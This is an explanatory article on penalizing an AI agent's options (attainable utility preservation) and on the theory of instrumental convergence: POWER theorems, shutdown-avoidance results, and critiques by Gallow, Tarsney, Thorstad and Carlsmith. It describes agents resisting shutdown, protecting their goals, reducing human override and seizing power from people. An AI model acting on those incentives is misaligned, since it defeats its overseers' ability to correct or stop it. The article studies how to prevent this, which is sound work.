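# Penalizing an AI agent's own options to discourage power-seeking

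## Agents, goals and options: the ideas needed

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a robot, a chess program or a program that carries out tasks on a computer network. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Power-seeking means gaining resources, access or freedom from control because these help towards some further goal. An agent with a harmless task might gain power at people's expense because power helps with the task. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adds that such an agent could become harder to control.

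One proposed remedy changes the agent's reward, the score that the agent acts to maximize. The designers subtract a penalty whenever an action changes how much the agent could achieve. The agent can still do its task, but any ability it picks up along the way now lowers its reward. It is not obvious that penalizing changes in an agent's own options can stop it from gaining power when power is useful. To find out, we need to measure both usefulness and options. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, has a standard way to do this.

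### The decision process

A robot is in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. Square 1 has a button, and a locked door beyond square 5 leads to a store of tools. The robot stands on square 3, where there is a key to the door. At each step it moves one square, takes the key, presses the button if it is on square 1, or does nothing. If it has the key, moving right from square 5 takes it through the door and gives it a tool.

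Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of one moment, including where the robot is, whether it has the key and whether the button is down. An action is one of the things the robot can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action, as MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains for students. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so how the robot got to square 3 doesn't affect where a step to the left will take it. In the corridor, every action has one certain result, which keeps the calculations short.

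A reward function specifies the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state or action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "walk left until you reach the button, then press it". Because rewards may come early or late, the process also has a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 now.

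Doing nothing also counts as an action, called the no-op and written ∅. It matters more here than in most of reinforcement learning because the penalty compares the agent's other actions with it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, interpret the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that one step.

### What the robot could achieve

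One goal gives the robot a reward of 1 when the button goes down and nothing otherwise. Another gives it a reward of 1 when it gets hold of a tool. The attainable utility of a goal is the discounted reward the robot would collect if it pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. V denotes the attainable utility at a state.

Before the robot takes the key, the button is three steps away (two moves and a press), so V for the button goal is 0.9³ = 0.729. A tool is four steps away (take the key, walk two squares, go through the door), so V for the tool goal is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Once the robot has the key, the button is still three steps away and its V stays at 0.729. The tools are now three steps away too, so their V rises to 0.729.

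A related quantity, Q, is the reward the robot would collect if it took a given action in a given state and then pursued the goal as well as possible. We can use Q to compare two actions in the same state.

| Goal | V before taking the key | V after taking the key | Q of taking the key | Q of doing nothing (∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Get a tool | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |

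For the button goal, taking the key and standing still each waste one step. For the tool goal, taking the key is better than standing still by 0.066. This difference is how much the key adds to the robot's options, measured from the moment of choice.

The gap is only 0.066 because attainable utility counts everything within the robot's reach, and the key was already within reach. Lifting it off the hook just brought the tools one step nearer. If a caretaker is about to remove the key for good unless the robot takes it now, doing nothing puts the tools permanently out of reach. Q for the no-op then drops to 0, and the gap grows about tenfold, to 0.656, although the robot makes the same movement. If somebody switches the robot off permanently, V falls to 0 for both the button and the tools.

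### Final and instrumental goals

While the button works, a robot rewarded only for pressing it will leave the key where it is. Suppose instead that the button is stuck and only a tool will free it. The best policy is then to take the key, walk into the store, carry a tool back to square 1 and press the button. This takes ten steps, so its value is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. Every policy that leaves the key on its hook has value 0.

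The robot's reward function has not changed. Pressing the button is still its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The key and the tool have become instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return. Most people file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, not because they have a drive to fill in the form. An agent can gain power for the same kind of reason. Nothing in the robot resembles greed or ambition, and its reward function does not reward having keys.

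Money, energy, computing hardware and staying switched on help with many more goals than a key that opens one store. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) adopts what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is an ability to achieve a range of goals, regardless of how its owner uses it. Since V already expresses the ability to achieve one goal, the paper averages a version of V over many goals to get a formal measure, written POWER. Alexander Turner, the first author, pointed out on AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers, that ordinary language also connects power with ability, since the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

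On this view, an agent can have power without using it. A robot that pockets the key, walks left and presses a working button never uses the key to get at the tools, but its V for the tool goal still rose when it took the key. A penalty tied to V therefore takes effect as soon as the robot takes the key, before any tool has left the store. This helps if the aim is to prevent misuse, but a robot that would never have misused anything receives the same penalty.

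### The remedy in its general form

The task that the designers want done is the primary goal. Write R for its reward function, s for the state and a for the action. The remedy replaces R with

R(s, a) − λ × (change in the agent's options caused by a)

where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, the number that sets how heavily the penalty counts against the primary goal. To measure the change, designers can pick some auxiliary goals, reward functions that serve only as gauges, and see how far the action shifts the agent's attainable utility for each.

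In the corridor example, the button is the primary goal, the tools are the only auxiliary goal, and the penalty applies only to taking the key. The change is the 0.066 from the table. When the button works, the penalty makes no difference because the robot doesn't need the key. When the button is stuck, the outcome depends on the penalty weight λ. At λ = 1, the plan with the key is worth 0.349 − 0.066 = 0.283, so the robot takes the key. At λ = 6, the penalty is 0.394, which is more than the plan's value of 0.349, so the robot stays where it is and the button stays up. A weight high enough to stop the robot from taking the key also stops it from doing any task that needs the key.

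Krakovna and colleagues argue for penalizing changes rather than forbidding them outright. They give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. If the robot must never do anything irreversible, it cannot break an egg. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds the robot saves by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

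The approach is attractive mainly because it needs no description of human values. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes the more usual approach, in which designers give the AI a goal such as filtering spam, then add that it must not kill anyone. As the AI becomes more capable, they have to add that it must not imprison people, reduce their happiness or liberty, and so on. If someone could define a limit on how much the AI changes the world, this list would be unnecessary.

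Turner makes a similar case for options in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He gives the example of a factory robot with a slightly wrong reward function. Spilling paint would set back every goal that calls for a clean floor, and wrecking a machine would set back every goal that involves the machine's products. The goal the designers should have given the robot is very likely among those. So a robot that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even though nobody has told it which one that is, and the designers can then correct their mistake. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that when he wrote his first paper on the method in 2019, he could not formally explain why this should hold. His informal explanation was that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve another.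 An agent that dies can achieve neither, and one that becomes faster will probably do better at both.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned an awkward step in this argument. When a robot breaks a vase, the owner bears the loss, so why measure what the robot can do rather than what people can do? Turner gave two answers. First, designers know the robot's possible actions, whereas a person's are hard to quantify. Second, as long as people can correct the robot and it remains able to do the right thing, its abilities limit how much they can lose. He agreed that the method therefore presupposes an agent that accepts correction. That is a demanding condition for a remedy for power-seeking. It makes sense to preserve an obedient robot's options because they are in effect its owner's, but a robot that has slipped out of control is a rival, and preserving its options does the owner no good.

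The designers still have to choose λ, define what counts as doing nothing, and decide what the auxiliary goals are about. Filan raised the case of a room full of air, where people care about temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Turner suggested stating the auxiliary goals in the same terms as the primary one. This requires far less than a theory of human values, but it does involve some human judgement about which features of the world matter.

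### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he gave the example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged, because it can't play chess when it is off, and gathers space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. He also doubted that barriers against self-improvement would hold, and mentioned in passing that a system might build "proxy agents" to do what it could not do itself. The philosopher Bostrom gave the shared tendencies their current name, instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival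 and resources. One response was the search for "low impact" agents. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015, wrote the AI's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R (here the penalty, not the reward) is the AI's impact on the world and μ is the weight. They measured impact against a world in which nobody had ever managed to turn the AI on. One of their candidate measures came close to using auxiliary goals, since it took a large set of different utility functions and checked that the AI's being on made little expected difference to any of them. Krakovna and colleagues focused on what the agent itself could still do, and penalized actions that made states of the world harder for it to reach. Turner widened this from reaching states to pursuing arbitrary goals, and called the result attainable utility preservation (AUP). The early test cases involved broken vases and crates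 stuck in corners, and power became the central concern only later. Turner told AXRP that with a highly capable AI he would expect broken vases to be a minor matter and the greatest loss to come from the AI taking power from people. He concedes in his thesis that it contains no method that reliably prevents this. Naiff and Goel (2023), reviewing the proposals in *Low-impact agency*, still found a formal definition of low impact elusive.

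## Why many different goals favour gaining power

The corridor robot needed the key only when its button was stuck, so we had to know its task to predict whether it would take the key. If instrumental convergence is true, we can predict some of an agent's behaviour, such as trying to stay switched on, without knowing its goal.

### The informal argument

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist being unplugged. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that machines that fetch coffee or make paperclips have the same reason. An agent also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone reprograms a paperclip-maximizing machine to minimize paperclips, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason, given its present goal, to prevent the change. Tarsney counts survival, resources, information and better reasoning as forms of power, since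 an agent that still exists can do at least something towards its goal, and one with more resources or knowledge can do more.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. The machine turns the whole planet, including its people, into computing hardware, because more hardware makes a proof more likely. Turner and colleagues cite this story along with an objection from several well-known researchers, who say it attributes human instincts to machines. To find out who is right, they studied the optimal policies in a decision process, which involves no instincts. Turner told AXRP that he also wanted to explain why preserving the ability to pursue random goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

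The informal argument leaves two things vague. "More power" needs a measure, and "most goals" needs a way of counting goals.

### The definition of POWER

POWER averages attainable utility over many goals. To specify which goals, Turner and colleagues start from a distribution D, a rule for drawing reward functions at random. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R drawn from D, of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

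Here V_R(s, γ) is the attainable utility at state s when the goal is R, and R(s) is the reward the agent collects at each step it spends in s.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change the reward it gets there. Without the subtraction, a prison cell with a high reward would appear to give the agent a lot of power.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the agent's total discounted reward into a weighted average per step. From the next step onwards, the rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although the agent has no more control over its future. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides the total by this sum, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

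V_R is calculated for an agent that pursues R as well as it can, and the averaging over goals comes afterwards. This order matters because the agent can then pick a different future for each goal, which makes the average high in a state with many ways forward. If there is only one way forward, the agent gets the same future whatever the goal, and that future will suit only some goals.

Empowerment is an older measure from information theory. In an environment without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps arbitrarily, and they give an environment where empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. POWER instead uses the discount factor, which is already part of the decision process.

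### Shutdown or the hub

An agent in a start state has two actions. One puts it in a permanent shutdown state. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can move to any one of three states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. For a household robot, these three states might be tending the garden, sorting the post and guarding the gate.

If we know nothing about the robot's goal, we can represent this by giving each state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. One draw might give shutdown 0.6, A 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4. If γ is close to 1, the single step in the hub hardly affects the total reward, so the best policy is to head for the lasting state with the largest reward, here B. If shutdown's reward were 0.95 instead, the best policy would be to switch off. Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to have the largest reward, so shutting down is optimal for 1/4 of draws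 and going to the hub is optimal for 3/4.

The hub has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for shutdown. A robot that has shut down receives the shutdown reward at every step, and the average of a uniform draw is 1/2. A robot in the hub receives the largest of three draws. All three fall below a number x with probability x³, so the average of the largest is 3/4 (for n draws, it is n/(n + 1)).

The hub would be optimal 3/4 of the time under any reward distribution that treats the four lasting states alike and rules out ties. Its POWER is also 3/4 here, but that figure would change with the shape of the distribution.

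How patient the robot is affects its choice as well. For any γ, going to the hub is better than switching off when

(1 − γ) × (reward of the hub) + γ × (largest of A, B and C) > (reward of shutdown)

Since the shutdown reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that this holds is the average of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 0 the robot looks only one step ahead, so later rewards don't count and the hub's open options are worth nothing. The hub and shutdown are then equally likely to be the better choice, and Turner and colleagues find the same even split in their own example. The probability that the hub is better rises to 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.75 as γ approaches 1.

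With 99 lasting states behind the hub instead of three, a patient robot would choose the hub in 99 draws out of 100. Turner makes the general point in his thesis that the more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of goals that favour seeking it. But POWER itself soon levels off. Going from one lasting state to three raises it by 0.25, while going from 99 to 199 raises it by only 0.005.

This result does not depend on shutdown being unpleasant for the robot. Any single state is likely to lose against three others, so state A is also the best choice in only a quarter of the draws. Shutdown is different because the robot cannot leave it. Turner and colleagues compare this with a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. Under most goals, the robot will not stay on that spot for ever, but it may well pass through on its way somewhere else. It cannot pass through shutdown, so if another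 state serves its goal best, it has to avoid shutdown entirely.

### Swapping the rewards

The hub had more POWER because we drew the rewards without favouring any state. If D contained only goals that reward shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that holds for any starting goal or distribution, and they got it by swapping rewards between states.

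Take a goal for which shutdown is best, and exchange the reward of shutdown with that of A, B or C.

| Goal | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice for a patient robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Shutdown |
| Shutdown and A swapped | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Hub, then A |
| Shutdown and B swapped | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Hub, then B |
| Shutdown and C swapped | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Hub, then C |

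One goal that favours shutdown has produced three that favour the hub. The same swap never turns two different shutdown goals into the same hub goal, because repeating the swap restores the original goal. Different swaps also produce different hub goals, because each puts the largest reward in a different state. So at least three times as many goals favour the hub as favour shutdown. We can check this by listing every way to assign the four numbers to the four states. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of the 24 assignments, and the other 18 favour the hub.

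A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. Their theorems guarantee that at least half of each orbit favours the action with more options, counting ties. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result by counting several swaps at once. For a small environment with one shutdown state and three other lasting states, they prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, as in the hub example.

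"Most" here counts every rearrangement equally, however unlikely it is that anyone would build a machine with that goal, so it is not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants a robot to switch off at night can reward it for doing so, and the 18 rearrangements that favour the hub will not change what that robot does. The count is informative when we have no idea which member of the orbit we will get, or when small mistakes in specifying a goal could give us a neighbouring one instead.

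### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues define "more options" by listing, for each starting state, how much discounted time the agent would spend in every state under each policy. One state offers at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second state's list into part of the first's. The state with more options then has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount factor. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and one part contains a copy of the other under such a swap, the action that leads to more options also tends to be optimal.

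Exact copies are rare. Even the hub example doesn't qualify, because the robot reaches shutdown in one step but needs two to reach A. A separate theorem covers such cases for agents that maximize their average reward per step over unlimited time. The steps taken along the way don't affect that average, so the theorem compares only the places where the agent can end up. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Running into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. For most reward functions, the player should therefore avoid the ghost, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real score.

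Although POWER is an average of what the agent can achieve, an action that gains more of it is not by definition more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three lasting states. Another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. The theorem about long-run averages applies most directly when choosing one option rules out the final outcomes of the other, as switching off permanently does.

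The theorems also assume a finite environment whose state the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is optimal for its reward function. Finding such a policy requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. Irregular random events can also stop two sets of options from matching. Tarsney adds that a discounted sum of rewards is a fairly specific kind of goal. He instead uses finite decision trees and lets the agent care about final outcomes in any way. He also finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but he proves that we cannot rank many pairs of options by power unless we know something about the goal.

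POWER assumes that an agent acts optimally, even if it doesn't know how to. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so POWER treats the jackpot as attainable. They propose a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. Their example has five possible endings, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the variant gives 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 for one that has discovered three of the endings, and 5/6 for one that knows all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning about its surroundings, even if it stays where it is.

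### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency can persist in agents that are not perfectly optimal, which matters because no trained system is. The table of swaps shows why. The argument there relied on the agent's choices being exchanged when two rewards were exchanged, but it did not need the agent to prefer large rewards. For example, an agent that always picks the lasting state with the smallest reward would also end up in A, B or C for 18 of the 24 rearrangements.

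Every decision rule has some setting that we can change, such as a reward function. Suppose some settings make shutdown more likely than A, B and C together. The rule is retargetable from shutdown to the other outcomes if a fixed swap turns every such setting into one that makes A, B and C together more likely than shutdown. If n swaps do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour A, B and C as favour shutdown. The setting doesn't have to be a goal. In one toy case it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the *Pac-Man* player runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. If 1 is swapped with any other number, the player avoids the ghost.

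One of the rules they cover is satisficing, under which an agent chooses at random among all outcomes whose value reaches some threshold. A satisficer can still favour the hub, although an agent that needs only a hundred paperclips has no obvious use for the whole planet. Suppose the hub example has the same four rewards, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. The states with rewards 0.9 and 0.5 are then acceptable. In 12 of the 24 rearrangements, shutdown is one of these two states, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose shutdown or the hub. In the other 12, both acceptable states lie behind the hub, so the satisficer always goes there. The next table gives the results for other thresholds.

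| Threshold | Acceptable states | Favour shutdown | Tie | Favour the hub | Average probability of the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 3/4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3/4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 3/4 |

Lowering the satisficer's standard does not change its average probability of choosing shutdown. If k of the four states are acceptable, shutdown is among them in k/4 of the rearrangements, and the satisficer then picks it with probability 1/k, so the average is 1/4 for every k. A less demanding satisficer favours the hub more consistently, because when all four states are acceptable it picks one at random, and three of the four are reached through the hub.

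Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose better outcomes with exponentially higher probability, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options. More generally, the result covers any rule that depends only on the expected value of the available outcomes, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. So making the agent less ambitious does not remove the tendency if it still chooses by comparing the values of outcomes.

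A satisficer in this sense chooses an outcome and then does whatever is necessary to bring it about. If it instead chose at random between the two actions in the start state, it would switch off half the time. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with a car. Turning the steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a random destination, which almost always requires fuel and a working engine. They consider an agent less worrying, and also less useful, if its actions can be retargeted but its final outcomes cannot.

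Retargeting also requires some competence. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously difficult adventure game, the player starts in a room with a key, while swords, torches and amulets lie in other rooms. If the designers assign each kind of item a positive reward, then by the swapping argument at least three times as many arrangements of those rewards favour leaving the first room as favour staying, provided the player can collect whatever is worth most. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scores nothing in this game because it never reaches the key. It never finds a sword either, so changing the reward for swords cannot affect what it does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people want systems that they can direct to many different tasks. Their example of a rule that is not retargetable is one that always picks the same outcome,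 so changing its goal could not give it a new task.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking power from people

The theorems' strongest result concerns shutdown. If shutdown is permanent and the agent can reach other lasting states, a patient optimal agent does better by staying on under most reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting rearrangements of a reward function. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. To do so, the agent needs an available action that prevents shutdown; if a robot cannot reach its switch, for example, people can turn it off whatever its reward function favours.

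They also conjecture, without proving it, that patient optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they "do not yet formally understand" when gaining POWER takes power away from others. In his thesis, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which he also does not prove. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that there is hardly any argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources, and that counting rearranged goals is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave.

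The mathematics leaves this gap because the decision process contains only one agent. People appear in it, if at all, as part of the transition rule, and POWER measures only what the agent could achieve, not what anyone else could. The hub might be an empty workshop that nobody else wants or a town's only power station. If it leads to three lasting states, its POWER is 3/4 in both cases, and the same share of goals favours going there. To show that agents would tend to take power from people, one would have to show that, in the real world, an agent can reach more outcomes by taking what people have than by leaving it alone or trading for it. The theorems also compare one choice with another, so they don't show how much power would be enough for an agent with a given goal.

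## Whether real AI systems can be expected to gain power

The theorems are about how many goals make keeping options open the best policy. To predict what a real system will do, we also need to know what it would have to give up to gain power, how likely it is to succeed, and which goals its training has given it.

### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom claims that certain things, such as resources, would help with many goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Whether an agent has good reason to pursue something depends on what it would have to give up, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and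 what else it could do. Gallow warns that the common phrase "the AI will be incentivised" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that having something would help the AI or that trying to get it would be rational.

Some people reply that a superintelligent AI would face few drawbacks in gaining power. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about the AI's desires. This is only partly convincing. Drawbacks do depend on desires, but a more capable agent is also more likely to succeed, which makes seeking power more attractive under almost any goal.

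Thorstad adds a third claim, that agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people don't find the prospect appealing. So an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care too little about people to be put off by such an outcome. A penalty on an agent's options could be worth having even if that argument fails, because designers may want to stop a system from picking up access it does not need.

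Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, for instance whether making the goal more likely to be achieved is enough.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The numbers are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. He then asks what Sia would do if it always chose the act with the highest expected satisfaction.

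If Sia has only two acts to choose from in a single decision, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With three or more, acts with more certain results are more likely to be best under random desires. Suppose two acts each lead to one known outcome, and a third tosses a fair coin between two other outcomes. The value of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, so it is less often very high or very low, and the best of three values is usually high. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the coin toss is the best act about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. For an act that spreads its probability over a huge number of outcomes, the chance of being best falls towards 25%. Gallow proves that no act's chance can be lower than this when there are three acts and no two share an outcome.

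Gallow finds two more biases. In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, for the same reason as the paperclip machine. Sia also favours acts that lead to more choices, as the robot did in the hub example, so on this point he agrees with Turner and colleagues.

Gallow disagrees with them about survival. In the hub example, shutting down both ended the robot's activity and closed off its options, so we could not tell which made shutdown a poor choice. Gallow separates the two effects with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so with random desires Sia is more likely to play the first round, although five rounds in a row would kill it about 60% of the time.

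The example shows that a bias towards further choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. But it relies on an unusual environment in which risking death is the only way to get more choices. A machine that stays switched on usually has more choices than one that doesn't. Gallow accepts that the answer depends on the situation, but he does not estimate how often each kind occurs. To predict that an agent will protect itself, we therefore need facts about its surroundings as well as the assumption that its desires are random.

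Comparing acts in pairs can also mislead. Suppose Sia has 100 complete plans and 99 of them begin with fetching a tool. In any pair, each plan may be equally likely to be the better one, but if all 100 are equally likely to be best, Sia fetches the tool 99 times out of 100. The result depends on how many plans share a first step and on how we assign probabilities to the desires behind them. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow identified his probability distribution over desires as the assumption to challenge, and asked his critics which distribution they would use instead.

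Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that because early shutdown would set back almost any goal, an agent that sees no benefit in being corrected has a reason to make people less likely to override it. Clark concedes that this argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

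### How far we can rank options by power

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes that every rearrangement of the agent's preferences is equally likely, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares two positions, X and Y, under four definitions of "more power".

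| What X offers compared with Y | Which position a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that Y offers, and others | X more often than Y |
| Every lottery that Y offers, with room to change each one slightly in any direction | X, with probability 1 |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | X at least as often as Y |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | X more often than Y |

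The second definition gives the strongest result because an agent that can move a little probability from any outcome to any other can always do better, whatever it prefers. All-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to giving an agent this ability. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach X. Free information is similar because an agent can ignore what it learns, so learning it never makes a lottery unavailable.

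Survival normally fits too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Gallow's roulette game does not contradict this, because Tarsney compares being alive with being dead, whereas Sia compares a safe ending with a gamble that may lead to more choices.

Most real decisions don't match any of the four rows, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

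| The agent's preferences | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that considers only one outcome bad wants the power to avoid it and so chooses X, while an agent that considers only one outcome good wants the power to promote it and so chooses Y. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that we cannot rank all positions by power without knowing more about the agent's goal.

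An agent that maximizes expected utility would never prefer another position to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete control. It is much less useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with many strong rivals, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things.

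### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Thorstad criticizes Joe Carlsmith's argument that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their designers did not intend, might seek power and disempower humanity. In a later essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in ways that nobody intended.

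The first group of conditions concerns agency. The AI has to make plans and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to understand the world well enough to notice ways to gain power and see what power would be useful for. An AI that can write a plan when asked does not necessarily meet these conditions, because its own behaviour may not follow from any plan.

The AI's motivation also matters. It must care at least a little about the effects of its actions on the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Extra computing hardware might help an AI with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, the AI may not have time to break into other computers. Carlsmith expects many useful tasks to be too short for an AI to gain power and use it. Helping a company grow for five years or managing a retirement portfolio would take longer. He thinks that existing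 AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, and that future ones probably will by default.

Carlsmith is less sure about incentives. An AI has to compare its best plan for going rogue with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the AI wants power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without the power. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. The money would be useful, but she may like her job, object to stealing and fear prison.

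We can put a simplified version into numbers. Let success be worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. Let p be the probability of success, c the cost of doing things it dislikes, and S the value of its best permitted plan. The AI then seeks power only if

p − c > S

If S is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the AI needs more than a 70% chance of success. If it can already get 0.95 by permitted means, it needs more than a 95% chance, even if it has no scruples. An AI can therefore find power very useful and still have good reason not to seek it.

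The penalty on an agent's options is meant to raise c. Tarsney considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the tendency towards power may remain on balance. Designers who impose a penalty are trying to make aversion more likely than attraction. They can also lower p, for example by improving computer security, or raise S by giving the AI a better permitted option. Carlsmith compares this combination to the way people prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

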